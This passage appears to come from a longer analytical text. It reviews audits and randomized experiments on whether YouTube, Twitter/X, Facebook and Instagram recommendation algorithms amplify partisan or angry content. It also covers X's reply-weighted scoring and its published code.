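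The two bot studies also disagree about which part of the site is more partisan. Haroon and colleagues found the strongest match with a user's politics on the homepage, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues found the homepage more moderate than the sidebar. One possible reason is that real far-right viewers also watch music, sport and repair videos, which can fill a homepage. A puppet that has watched only politics gives the system little other viewing history on which to base recommendations.

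When Hosseinmardi's bots switched from far-right to centrist viewing, the sidebar took about 30 videos to look like a centrist's, but the homepage still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90. This difference makes sense if, as YouTube says, the sidebar and homepage have separate ranking models, and it means an audit of one may be a poor guide to the other.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning at once

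Haroon and colleagues concluded that the system leans right. They gave some puppets equal numbers of very left-wing and very right-wing videos, and their homepages still leaned heavily right. Another 2023 audit, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, had the opposite result. It used 360 bots in six political groups, each with a new account, a common American name and its own phone number.

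A political lean depends on where researchers place the centre. Haroon and colleagues looked at people who had shared a video on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing ($L$) and right-wing ($R$) accounts they followed:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

A video whose sharers follow 45 right-wing and 30 left-wing accounts gets a slant score of 0.2, just enough to count as "right". The score reflects who shares videos on Twitter as well as their content.

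Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead gave each video its channel's score, which came from a model based partly on Reddit data, and left out the 20 per cent of videos that had no score. A gardening video on a conservative commentator's channel would count as conservative under their method, but perhaps not under Haroon's. Without shared labels, the audits cannot settle whether YouTube leans left or right.

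### Averages and small groups

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that 0.6 per cent of their 1,181 participants accounted for most of the time spent on extremist channels. These viewers had high levels of racial and gender resentment, and often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube routinely draws in ordinary viewers, although some subscriptions may have started with a recommendation before the study began. Because the heaviest viewers were only a handful of people, the study provides little evidence about how each of them came to these channels.

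Because far-right viewers are rare, Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately overrepresented them in their main experiment. The far-right cluster made up 1.12 per cent of the viewing histories in their sample, but 93 of the 125 histories in the experiment came from it. Even so, the group with the heaviest far-right viewing contained only 17 histories.

Liu and colleagues studied whether the videos change people's minds, which cannot be determined from recommendation logs. Participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. In a slanted system, three of the four shared the political direction of the last video, compared with two in a balanced system. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total.

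The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Under the slanted system, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. The choice of opening video did shift the attitudes of some moderates, which shows that the experiment could detect fairly small changes. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, and sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that did not.

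This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on the average viewer. It is weaker evidence about months of use, other topics or the personalised system, because YouTube produced the recommendations without any user's watch history. The two systems also differed by only one video in four.

The experiments could easily have missed a rare effect. Suppose slanted recommendations shift one person in 1,000 by half the length of a 0-to-1 attitude scale and leave everyone else unchanged. The average would move by 0.0005, but the smallest shifts the first three experiments could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04. More than 2.1 billion people log in to YouTube each month, so one in 1,000 would be over two million people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a small, susceptible group.

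### A changing platform

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce the spread of what it calls borderline content and harmful misinformation. It claimed that the change cut the time people spent watching such videos by 50 to 70 per cent. Tufekci wrote before the change, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023. Both could be right about the system as it was at the time. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot recreate the old YouTube. Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by making the recommendations more slanted than those they had collected.

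On Shorts, YouTube's newer feed of brief vertical videos, the next clip follows with a swipe, so a bot that accepts whatever comes next behaves more like a person than it would on the main site. Viewers mainly choose how long to watch each clip. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) therefore varied the viewing time, collecting recommendations after 3 seconds, 15 seconds or a full viewing. The researchers started from more than 4,000 videos, about half of them on the South China Sea dispute, and recorded 50 recommendations from each video for each viewing time. They found that the recommendations drifted from politics towards entertainment.

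*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) cites earlier studies with similar findings, in which controversial starting videos on short-video platforms quickly led to apolitical ones. This is the opposite of a political rabbit hole, but interpreting it also requires a baseline. If most Shorts are entertainment, even choosing the next clip at random would lead away from politics, so the drift alone does not show that the ranking demotes political videos.

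Most of these political audits also concern the United States. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of whether platforms favour colonial content, ran sock puppets on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language. It recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately, and used each puppet only once so that earlier viewing could not affect later runs. Researchers cannot use an American audit to predict what such an account will see, because the available videos and the viewers who supply the training data are different.

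More bots would reduce random error in all these audits, but the audits would still not compare real people who see ranked recommendations with similar people who do not. A platform can make that comparison by turning the ranking off for randomly chosen users.

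## Twitter, Meta and X: experiments that switched the ranking off

When Twitter introduced machine-learning ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This let the company compare the two feeds on real users, which YouTube's outside auditors could not do. Meta and a group of academics ran a similar comparison during the 2020 American election. In 2023 a team of economists ran one on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help.

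### Twitter's holdback group

In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this holdback group with another random sample, 4 per cent of users, who had the ranked feed. The authors worked for Twitter, one as a paid consultant. The ranked feed used deep-learning models to predict likes, replies and retweets from inputs such as a post's topic and the user's past engagement with its author. It also inserted some posts from accounts the user did not follow.

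The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. From 1 April to 15 August 2020, they counted how many people in each group saw the legislators' posts. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of posts on a given day, they defined amplification as

$$\text{amplification} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{ranked}} + 1}{4\,n_{\text{chron}} + 4} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

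Here $n_{\text{ranked}}$ and $n_{\text{chron}}$ are the numbers of people with the ranked and chronological feeds, respectively, who saw at least one of the posts. Multiplying by 4 adjusts for the difference in group size, and the added constants prevent division by zero.

If a country had 10,000 users in the chronological group and 40,000 in the ranked group, and 500 of the first group and 3,000 of the second saw a party's posts on a particular day, the amplification would be 3,001/2,004 − 1, or about 50 per cent. A user with the ranked feed would be one and a half times as likely to see the party's posts.

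All the major parties had positive amplification, as expected, because the ranked feed could show a politician's posts to people who would not otherwise have received them. But the gain differed between parties. In Canada it was 43 per cent for the Liberals and 167 per cent for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in all seven countries except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than mainstream parties.

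### Equal politicians, unequal parties

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. They explain that both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people on chronological feeds and 200 on ranked feeds, in groups of equal size. All four politicians have an amplification of 100 per cent, but their parties can still differ:

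| | Left party | Right party |
|---|---|---|
| People who see both politicians, chronological | 0 | 100 |
| People who see at least one, chronological | 200 | 100 |
| People who see both politicians, ranked | 100 | 100 |
| People who see at least one, ranked | 300 | 300 |
| Party's amplification | 50% | 200% |

The right-wing party gains more only because its two politicians started with the same audience. The party figures also give more weight to politicians with large audiences, while the individual comparison weights every politician equally. So the study does not show that Twitter's models scored a post higher because a conservative had written it.

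The results for American news depended on who classified the outlets, as in the YouTube audits. With ratings from the company AllSides, the ranking amplified right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones, and both more than outlets in the centre. With ratings from another company, Ad Fontes, it amplified the most left-wing outlets unusually little, at 10.5 per cent, and the other groups differed little.

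Huszár and colleagues did not know why the parties fared differently. They suggested that parties might use Twitter in different ways, but left "understanding the precise causal mechanism" to further study. The inputs they describe do not include a party label, but models trained on past engagement could still treat parties differently, much as Facebook's ad delivery could skew by gender.

The researchers worked for Twitter, which had built the models and held the logs, so their study is good evidence that designers can measure an effect of their recommender without being able to explain it. It does not show that the cause was impossible to find, because they did not test parts of the ranking separately. Twitter could also have looked for the effect much sooner. It had kept the holdback group since June 2016, but the researchers conceived the project only in November 2019.

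The 1 per cent were not fully isolated from the ranking either. Someone might see a politician's post because of the ranking and retweet it to a follower in the chronological group. If 100 of the 500 chronological viewers in the example saw the party only because of such retweets, amplification without them would have been about 87 per cent instead of 50. Huszár and colleagues expect that such spillovers made them underestimate the ranking's effect.

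### Meta's three months in 2020

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, tried to measure both what people saw and what they thought, whereas Twitter's researchers had measured only what people saw. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed and left the rest on the normal one. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Iyer (2023) writes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that participants had accepted invitations at the top of their feeds and agreed to take a series of surveys.

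The Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platforms each day than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, or about a fifth less than the ranked group. The content also changed:

| Content | Average share of Facebook feed | Relative change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Relative change with chronological feed |
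|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources and fewer uncivil ones. One possible reason is that sorting by time removes the demotion of misinformation and also the predictions that favour posts likely to draw comments, which may include uncivil ones. The experiment cannot confirm this because it switched off the whole ranking at once and did not test these parts separately.

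The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce both disagreement on issues and affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. They found no significant change in either, or in political knowledge or other key attitudes. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why. Three months may have been too short to change attitudes, and participants had already been using the platforms for years and had other sources of information.

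Iyer adds that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could influence what those friends shared. Some participants also moved part of their time to TikTok and YouTube, where other recommenders selected what they saw. The experiment therefore tested removing one company's ranking from one person's feed, a much smaller change than removing ranking from all feeds.

A chronological feed may also be an odd baseline for Facebook. *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* (Tech Policy Press) argues that people's connections there make sense only with ranking. Someone who joined dozens of groups because ranking usually hides most of the groups' posts would receive all of them in a chronological feed, and the most active posters would crowd out the rest. That person might have joined fewer groups if Facebook had never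 ranked its feed.

### The ranking changed during the experiment

The ranked feed in Meta's experiment also differed from the usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes during the experiment to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

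Bagchi and colleagues found, in a separate set of Facebook data on news links, that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. This period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. They conclude that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds.

Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6 per cent of Facebook's ranked feed, and switching to the chronological feed raised this to about 4.4 per cent, an increase of 69 per cent. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent for the last 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the share in the usual ranked feed would have been roughly 3.0 per cent. The increase would then have been about 46 per cent. On these assumptions, Facebook's usual ranking still reduced exposure to untrustworthy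 sources, but by less than the published result suggests.

The calculation is approximate because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes, in which case the true drop was larger than 24 per cent.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their article that another ranking system might have given different results, and they answered the criticism in a letter that Science published alongside it. According to Startup Daily, Meta replied that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The exact timing and effects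 of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

The criticism matters less for the finding on attitudes. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), from the same project, describes an experiment that cut volunteers' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent. The cut had no measurable effect on numerous outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. A smaller cut during the chronological-feed experiment is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

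However, UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that the experiment's volunteers may not resemble other users, that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and that all the measurements came from Meta's own systems.

### X turns the ranking on as well as off

Guess and colleagues removed the ranking from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that also gave it to people who had not been using it. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they normally used. They assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

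Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. Random assignment split both sets of people roughly in half, creating four groups. These were their average results at the end:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
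| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed gave noticeably different answers from the other groups. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, former chronological users answered much like people who had used the ranked feed all along. On a combined measure of political attitudes, turning the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), while turning it off had no detectable effect.

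Neither switch in ranking significantly affected party identification or affective polarisation, which agrees with Meta's result. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare them reliably with Democrats.

### Follows outlast the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Political activists supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the ranked feeds and 22 per cent in the chronological ones, while news organisations supplied 11 per cent and 27 per cent. The ranked feeds also had more conservative posts (17.1 compared with 14.6 per cent), but the share of liberal posts barely differed.

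Many participants also let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists by the end of the study than those who stayed on the chronological one. The researchers found that the "Following" tab would show those who switched 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than it would show those who had not. Turning the ranking off had no such effect, since people kept following the accounts they had already chosen.

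A few follows can change a chronological feed considerably, because accounts that post more take up more of it. For example, a woman might follow 45 friends who each post once a day. She tries the ranked feed, discovers five activists who each post ten times a day, and follows them. When she returns to the chronological feed, the activists supply 50 of its 95 daily posts. More than half of her feed then comes from accounts she found through the ranking model, even though the model no longer ranks it.

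This may help explain why Meta's experiment found no change in attitudes. Its participants had probably built up their friends, pages and groups during years of ranked feeds, and kept them when the ranking stopped. The bots that replayed people's YouTube histories had a similar problem.

Twitter's holdback group comes closer to showing what a feed without such a past would be like, because its members never had a ranked home feed. But they still received personalised suggestions of accounts to follow, and Twitter's researchers did not survey their opinions.

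Gauthier and colleagues did not directly test the last step of their explanation, because no group had the ranking turned on and then off again. The press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The accounts that users newly followed make persistence likely, but measuring how long the changed opinions last would require a separate experiment.

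The asymmetry could also arise partly because different kinds of people initially chose each feed. The chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a user's wish for more control over what they see.

As with Twitter, the cause of the tilt in X's feed remains unknown. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like these may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests instead that the system promotes whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political posts in this setting happened to be conservative.

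The posts in the ranked feeds had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feeds, which fits his view. This difference does not rule out deliberate favouritism, because a system could favour both popular posts and conservative ones. The Twitter study found a rightward tilt in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company, which suggests that such a tilt did not require his ownership.

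### Changing part of the ranking, or everyone's feed

Switching the ranking off removes the engagement predictions, the scoring weights, the demotions and the posts from accounts a user does not follow, all at once. If one of these raises polarisation and another lowers it, the comparison may show no effect. Experiments that change a single part can be more informative. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several changes to feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Together, these changes narrowed the gap in feeling between the two American parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Adding news had a significant effect on its own, as did raising posts that bridge divisions while lowering toxic ones.

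These effects are small, but affective polarisation did not detectably change when researchers switched off the whole ranking at Meta and X. So individual parts of a ranking may affect an outcome even when switching off the whole ranking has no detectable effect on it.

The results also apply only to the versions of the systems that were tested. Huszár and colleagues measured Twitter in mid-2020, and Gauthier and colleagues measured X in the summer of 2023, before X adopted its current transformer. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so its ranking of untrustworthy sources there may now differ from both the emergency and the usual versions of 2020. A platform would have to repeat the comparison after every major change to know whether an old result still held.

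No experiment has switched off the ranking for a platform's entire population. If one did, publishers might start writing for a chronological feed, just as political parties said they adapted to Facebook's 2018 ranking change. People would also stop receiving posts that their friends had found through a ranked feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that its changes would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because of network effects and creators' incentives. Its experiments could not test that prediction.

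*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a version of X in which everyone has a chronological feed. In the simulation, political groups became less separated from each other, an effect that appears only when the network is studied as a whole. But the simulation counts a user as following a prominent account only if she retweeted it in the previous month. Most people also follow accounts they read but never retweet, so a real chronological feed would contain many posts missing from the simulated one.

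## X: how angry replies came to shape the feed

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed changed some people's opinions, but they switched the whole ranking on or off, so they could not tell which part was responsible. Other researchers have tried to find out why the feed promotes angry and uncongenial posts. They came to suspect one term in the scoring formula, the predicted reply. In August 2026 X's former head of product gave much the same explanation.

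### Political posts that users did not want

People may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. To separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension covered the screen and saved the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, about 20 each, in random order.

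The differences below are in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings:

| Rating by participants | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
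| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

In the ranked feeds, 62 per cent of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feeds. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall, but they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent longer on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

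The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings on whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's 20 or so posts by what that person said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A designer who replaced engagement with stated preferences might therefore trade one side effect for another. The test was narrow, though, because Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the posts, and there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote.

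The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, but the pattern was similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the posts instead. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate study using a browser extension, also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic posts. The behaviour is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is unclear, because Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement at the time and any of them could have favoured anger.

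### Values people hold and values the ranking promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how people engage with posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed an extension that saved their "For You" and "Following" feeds. They also answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values expressed in each post.

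For each value, the researchers estimated whether posts expressing it were more or less likely to make it from the followed accounts into the "For You" feed. They then compared the order in which a person ranked the 19 values with the order in which X promoted them. A negative correlation would mean that X tended to promote the values that person ranked low. They made the same comparison for the posts people engaged with:

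| Match with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts promoted by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Across all participants, the correlation was 0.302 for followed accounts and −0.150 for promoted posts. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to favour the posts from those accounts that fitted their values less well. In a second study, the correlation for promoted posts turned slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) but stayed negative for Democrats (−0.199). The gap between the parties is therefore better supported than the claim that the ranking works against everybody's values.

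Epstein and colleagues labelled the values expressed in posts, not anger, although journalists called the promoted posts "ragebait". X tended to promote posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others. Such a feed would conflict with the values of a Democrat who puts caring first and tradition last, even if she had never replied to anything.

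The authors suspect replies because these were the only kind of engagement that did not clearly fit people's values. But the correlations for replies are close to zero, and positive for Republicans, so they don't establish that people mostly reply to posts they dislike. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. However, likes and reposts, which made up over 90 per cent of the recorded engagement, tended to fit people's values.

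There are also few data on replies. Epstein and colleagues had value labels for 961 interactions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement. If that share holds for the labelled interactions, the finding is based on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The researchers recorded these interactions in the 24 hours after saving the feeds, so the replies cannot have shaped those feeds. The replies help explain the feeds only if people had been replying in much the same way before.

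### A rare response with a large weight

Replies could still have a large influence because the score weighted them heavily. Twitter published a set of weights in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* describes the first version, in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which made a reply equal to 27 likes. Epstein and colleagues cite the revised ratio, although X may have changed the weights again by the autumn of 2024. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, gives 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

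If the model's predicted probabilities are right on average, they add up to the actual number of responses. Out of 1,000 interactions in Epstein's study, 68 would be replies. Treating the other 932 as likes, the replies' share of the points under the 27-to-1 ratio is

$$\frac{68 \times 13.5}{68 \times 13.5 + 932 \times 0.5} = \frac{918}{1384} \approx 66\%$$

If the other 932 were all reposts, with a weight of 1, the share would be 50 per cent. So under the revised 2023 weights, fewer than 7 per cent of interactions would supply between half and two-thirds of the points from likes, reposts and replies. The result depends heavily on the ratio:

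| Weights | Likes to a reply | Replies' share of points, if all other interactions are likes |
|---|---|---|
| First published in 2023 | 54 | 80% |
| Revised in 2023 | 27 | 66% |
| August 2026 | 10 | 42% |

According to JOPR, an explanation in the code states that rare responses need larger weights to noticeably affect the score, so a high weight does not by itself mean that X valued replies so much more than likes. In this example, the other interactions outnumber replies by about 14 to 1. A weight ratio of 14 would therefore have given replies as much influence as the other interactions, but the 2023 revision set the ratio at nearly twice that.

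### The feedback loop, step by step

Suppose a woman on X follows a close friend, who follows her back, and a senator she cannot stand. The model predicts a 6 per cent chance that she will like the friend's hiking photo and a 0.4 per cent chance that she will reply to it. For the senator's latest post, it predicts a 0.5 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply. With the revised 2023 weights, the photo scores 0.084 and the senator's post 0.070.

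1. The photo ranks first, but she scrolls down to the senator's post and writes a furious reply.
2. X records that she replied. A furious reply and a friendly one both count as replies.
3. The reply becomes part of her history and of the data for the next round of training. The model now gives her a 1 per cent chance of replying to the senator's next post.
4. That post scores 0.138 and ranks above a similar photo from her friend. It needed only a predicted reply rate of about 0.6 per cent to do so.
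5. She sees more of the senator's posts, answers some of them, and supplies further evidence that she replies to him.

The model does not need to learn that she enjoys the senator's posts to put them at the top of her feed. They will still appear there even if it correctly predicts that she will hardly ever like one.

The system uses the weight only at step 4, when it adds up the predictions. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the algorithms seem to be "learning more from" replies than from other engagement, but the weight plays no part in training. X can therefore change what people see by editing one number, without retraining the model.

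The five steps alone would not produce the "runaway feedback loops" that Epstein and colleagues describe. If she replies to one in 100 of the senator's posts, showing her five times as many will bring five times as many replies, but the rate will still be 1 per cent, so a model that has learned this rate would not raise its prediction. For the loop to keep growing, something else has to change. Strangers may answer her and draw her into arguments that make her reply more often, or the senator may notice which posts spread furthest and write more of them, as European parties told Facebook they had done. She may also get tired of his posts and mute him, which would slow the loop.

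Epstein told Gault the study was observational, and the paper leaves causal tests of its proposed mechanism to future work. He did not know why Democrats fared worse. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they disagree with.

An experiment on Bluesky, a rival network where outsiders can build their own feeds, provides causal evidence about engagement ranking in general. Northwestern University (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One ranked posts by engagement, one diversified posts to limit extreme content, and one was chronological. The diversified and chronological feeds exposed people to less contentious content than the engagement-ranked feed. The researchers had built the feeds, so they knew how the feeds differed. But they compared whole feeds, so the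 result does not isolate the effect of predicted replies, and X's users and ranking weights are different.

### X's answer

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the PNAS paper by Epstein and colleagues on 18 August 2026, the day after its publication. In his post, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he called the reply predictor the "largest contributor" to ragebait and wrote that the company had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said that in July X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and claimed that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

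The published code suggests a smaller change than the phrase "15x" implies. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, or four times the normal value. The boost applies only to original posts by people who follow the user and whom the user follows back. In the example, after the woman's angry reply, the scores would be:

| Weights | Friend's photo | Senator's post |
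|---|---|---|
| Revised in 2023 (reply 13.5) | 0.084 | 0.138 |
| August 2026 without the boost (reply 5) | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| August 2026 with the boost (reply 20 for friends) | 0.110 | 0.053 |

The boost lifts the friend's photo above the senator's post without lowering the post's score. Someone with few mutual connections would notice little difference, and a friend whose posts start quarrels would get the boost too.

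No outside researcher appears to have checked Bier's claimed reduction. The Engadget reporter still saw plenty of provocative posts, but that is one person's feed. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* points out that X had not disclosed how it would measure success when it announced the change in July. Researchers could collect feeds again with a browser extension, but a simple comparison with 2024 could not separate the boost's effect from that of every other change since then. To isolate that effect, X would have to withhold the boost from randomly chosen users.

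X seems to have kept adjusting how it treats replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a social media thread about later releases of the code, Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply. According to X, predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count towards its rank. The final switch for this rule is not in the public code, so Mick could not confirm that it was on. Even if the rule is on, a post written to draw replies is easier to label than a senator's statement that happens to anger some readers.

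### "We were aware"

Bier's statement is evidence that the people who run a recommender can find out why it goes wrong. X's staff had identified a cause that outsiders could only infer from correlations. Bier had an interest in presenting the problem as solved, but less reason to admit that the company had known about it. However, his explanation concerns the feed of 2026, so it does not confirm what shaped the feeds of 2024.

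His earlier comments suggest that X learned of the problem by watching the feed in use. When he announced the change on 13 July, he wrote that "we noticed this data was missing from the algo", meaning data about which users follow each other. He added that this made the reply section feel like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). Digital Trends notes that X's published code had contained mutual-follow data since May. X did not explain whether the ranking had failed to receive the data or had given it too little weight.

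Some of this was foreseeable without running the recommender. Facebook's researchers warned in 2019 that angry comments counted as meaningful engagement, and journalists had published that finding by 2021. Anyone who read Twitter's revised weights in 2023 could see that a furious reply would count as much as 27 likes. But the weights did not show how often people reply in anger, or that the feed would fit Democrats' values less well than Republicans'.

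Bier did not say when or how X learned of the effect. If staff knew in 2024, the company left the ranking unchanged for up to two years. If they found out only in 2026, they had overlooked an effect they could have detected with an ordinary A/B test, by lowering the reply weight for a random group of users and counting the angry posts in their feeds.

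## X's published code: what it shows and what it leaves out

Outsiders could calculate how much a predicted reply affects a post's ranking because X published its scoring weights. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, X was the first very large platform to release its recommender's code in such detail. When X first released the code on 31 March 2023, Elon Musk wrote that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X has published several more versions, but people who read the code still cannot predict with reasonable accuracy what users will see.

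### The releases from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 release contained the scoring formula, and a companion repository gave the weights, including the heavy weight on replies. Key settings, the full set of inputs and the trained parameters were missing. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics called the release "highly redacted, incomplete", though it saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

Platforms often change their scoring weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The public code received no substantive update from July 2023 to September 2025. At the pace Musk described, the algorithm would have changed 400 to 800 times in that period.

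The September 2025 update added 65,319 lines, including code that connects the recommender to Grok, the large language model of Musk's company xAI. The published code soon went out of date. Social Media Today reports that Musk later said the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November.

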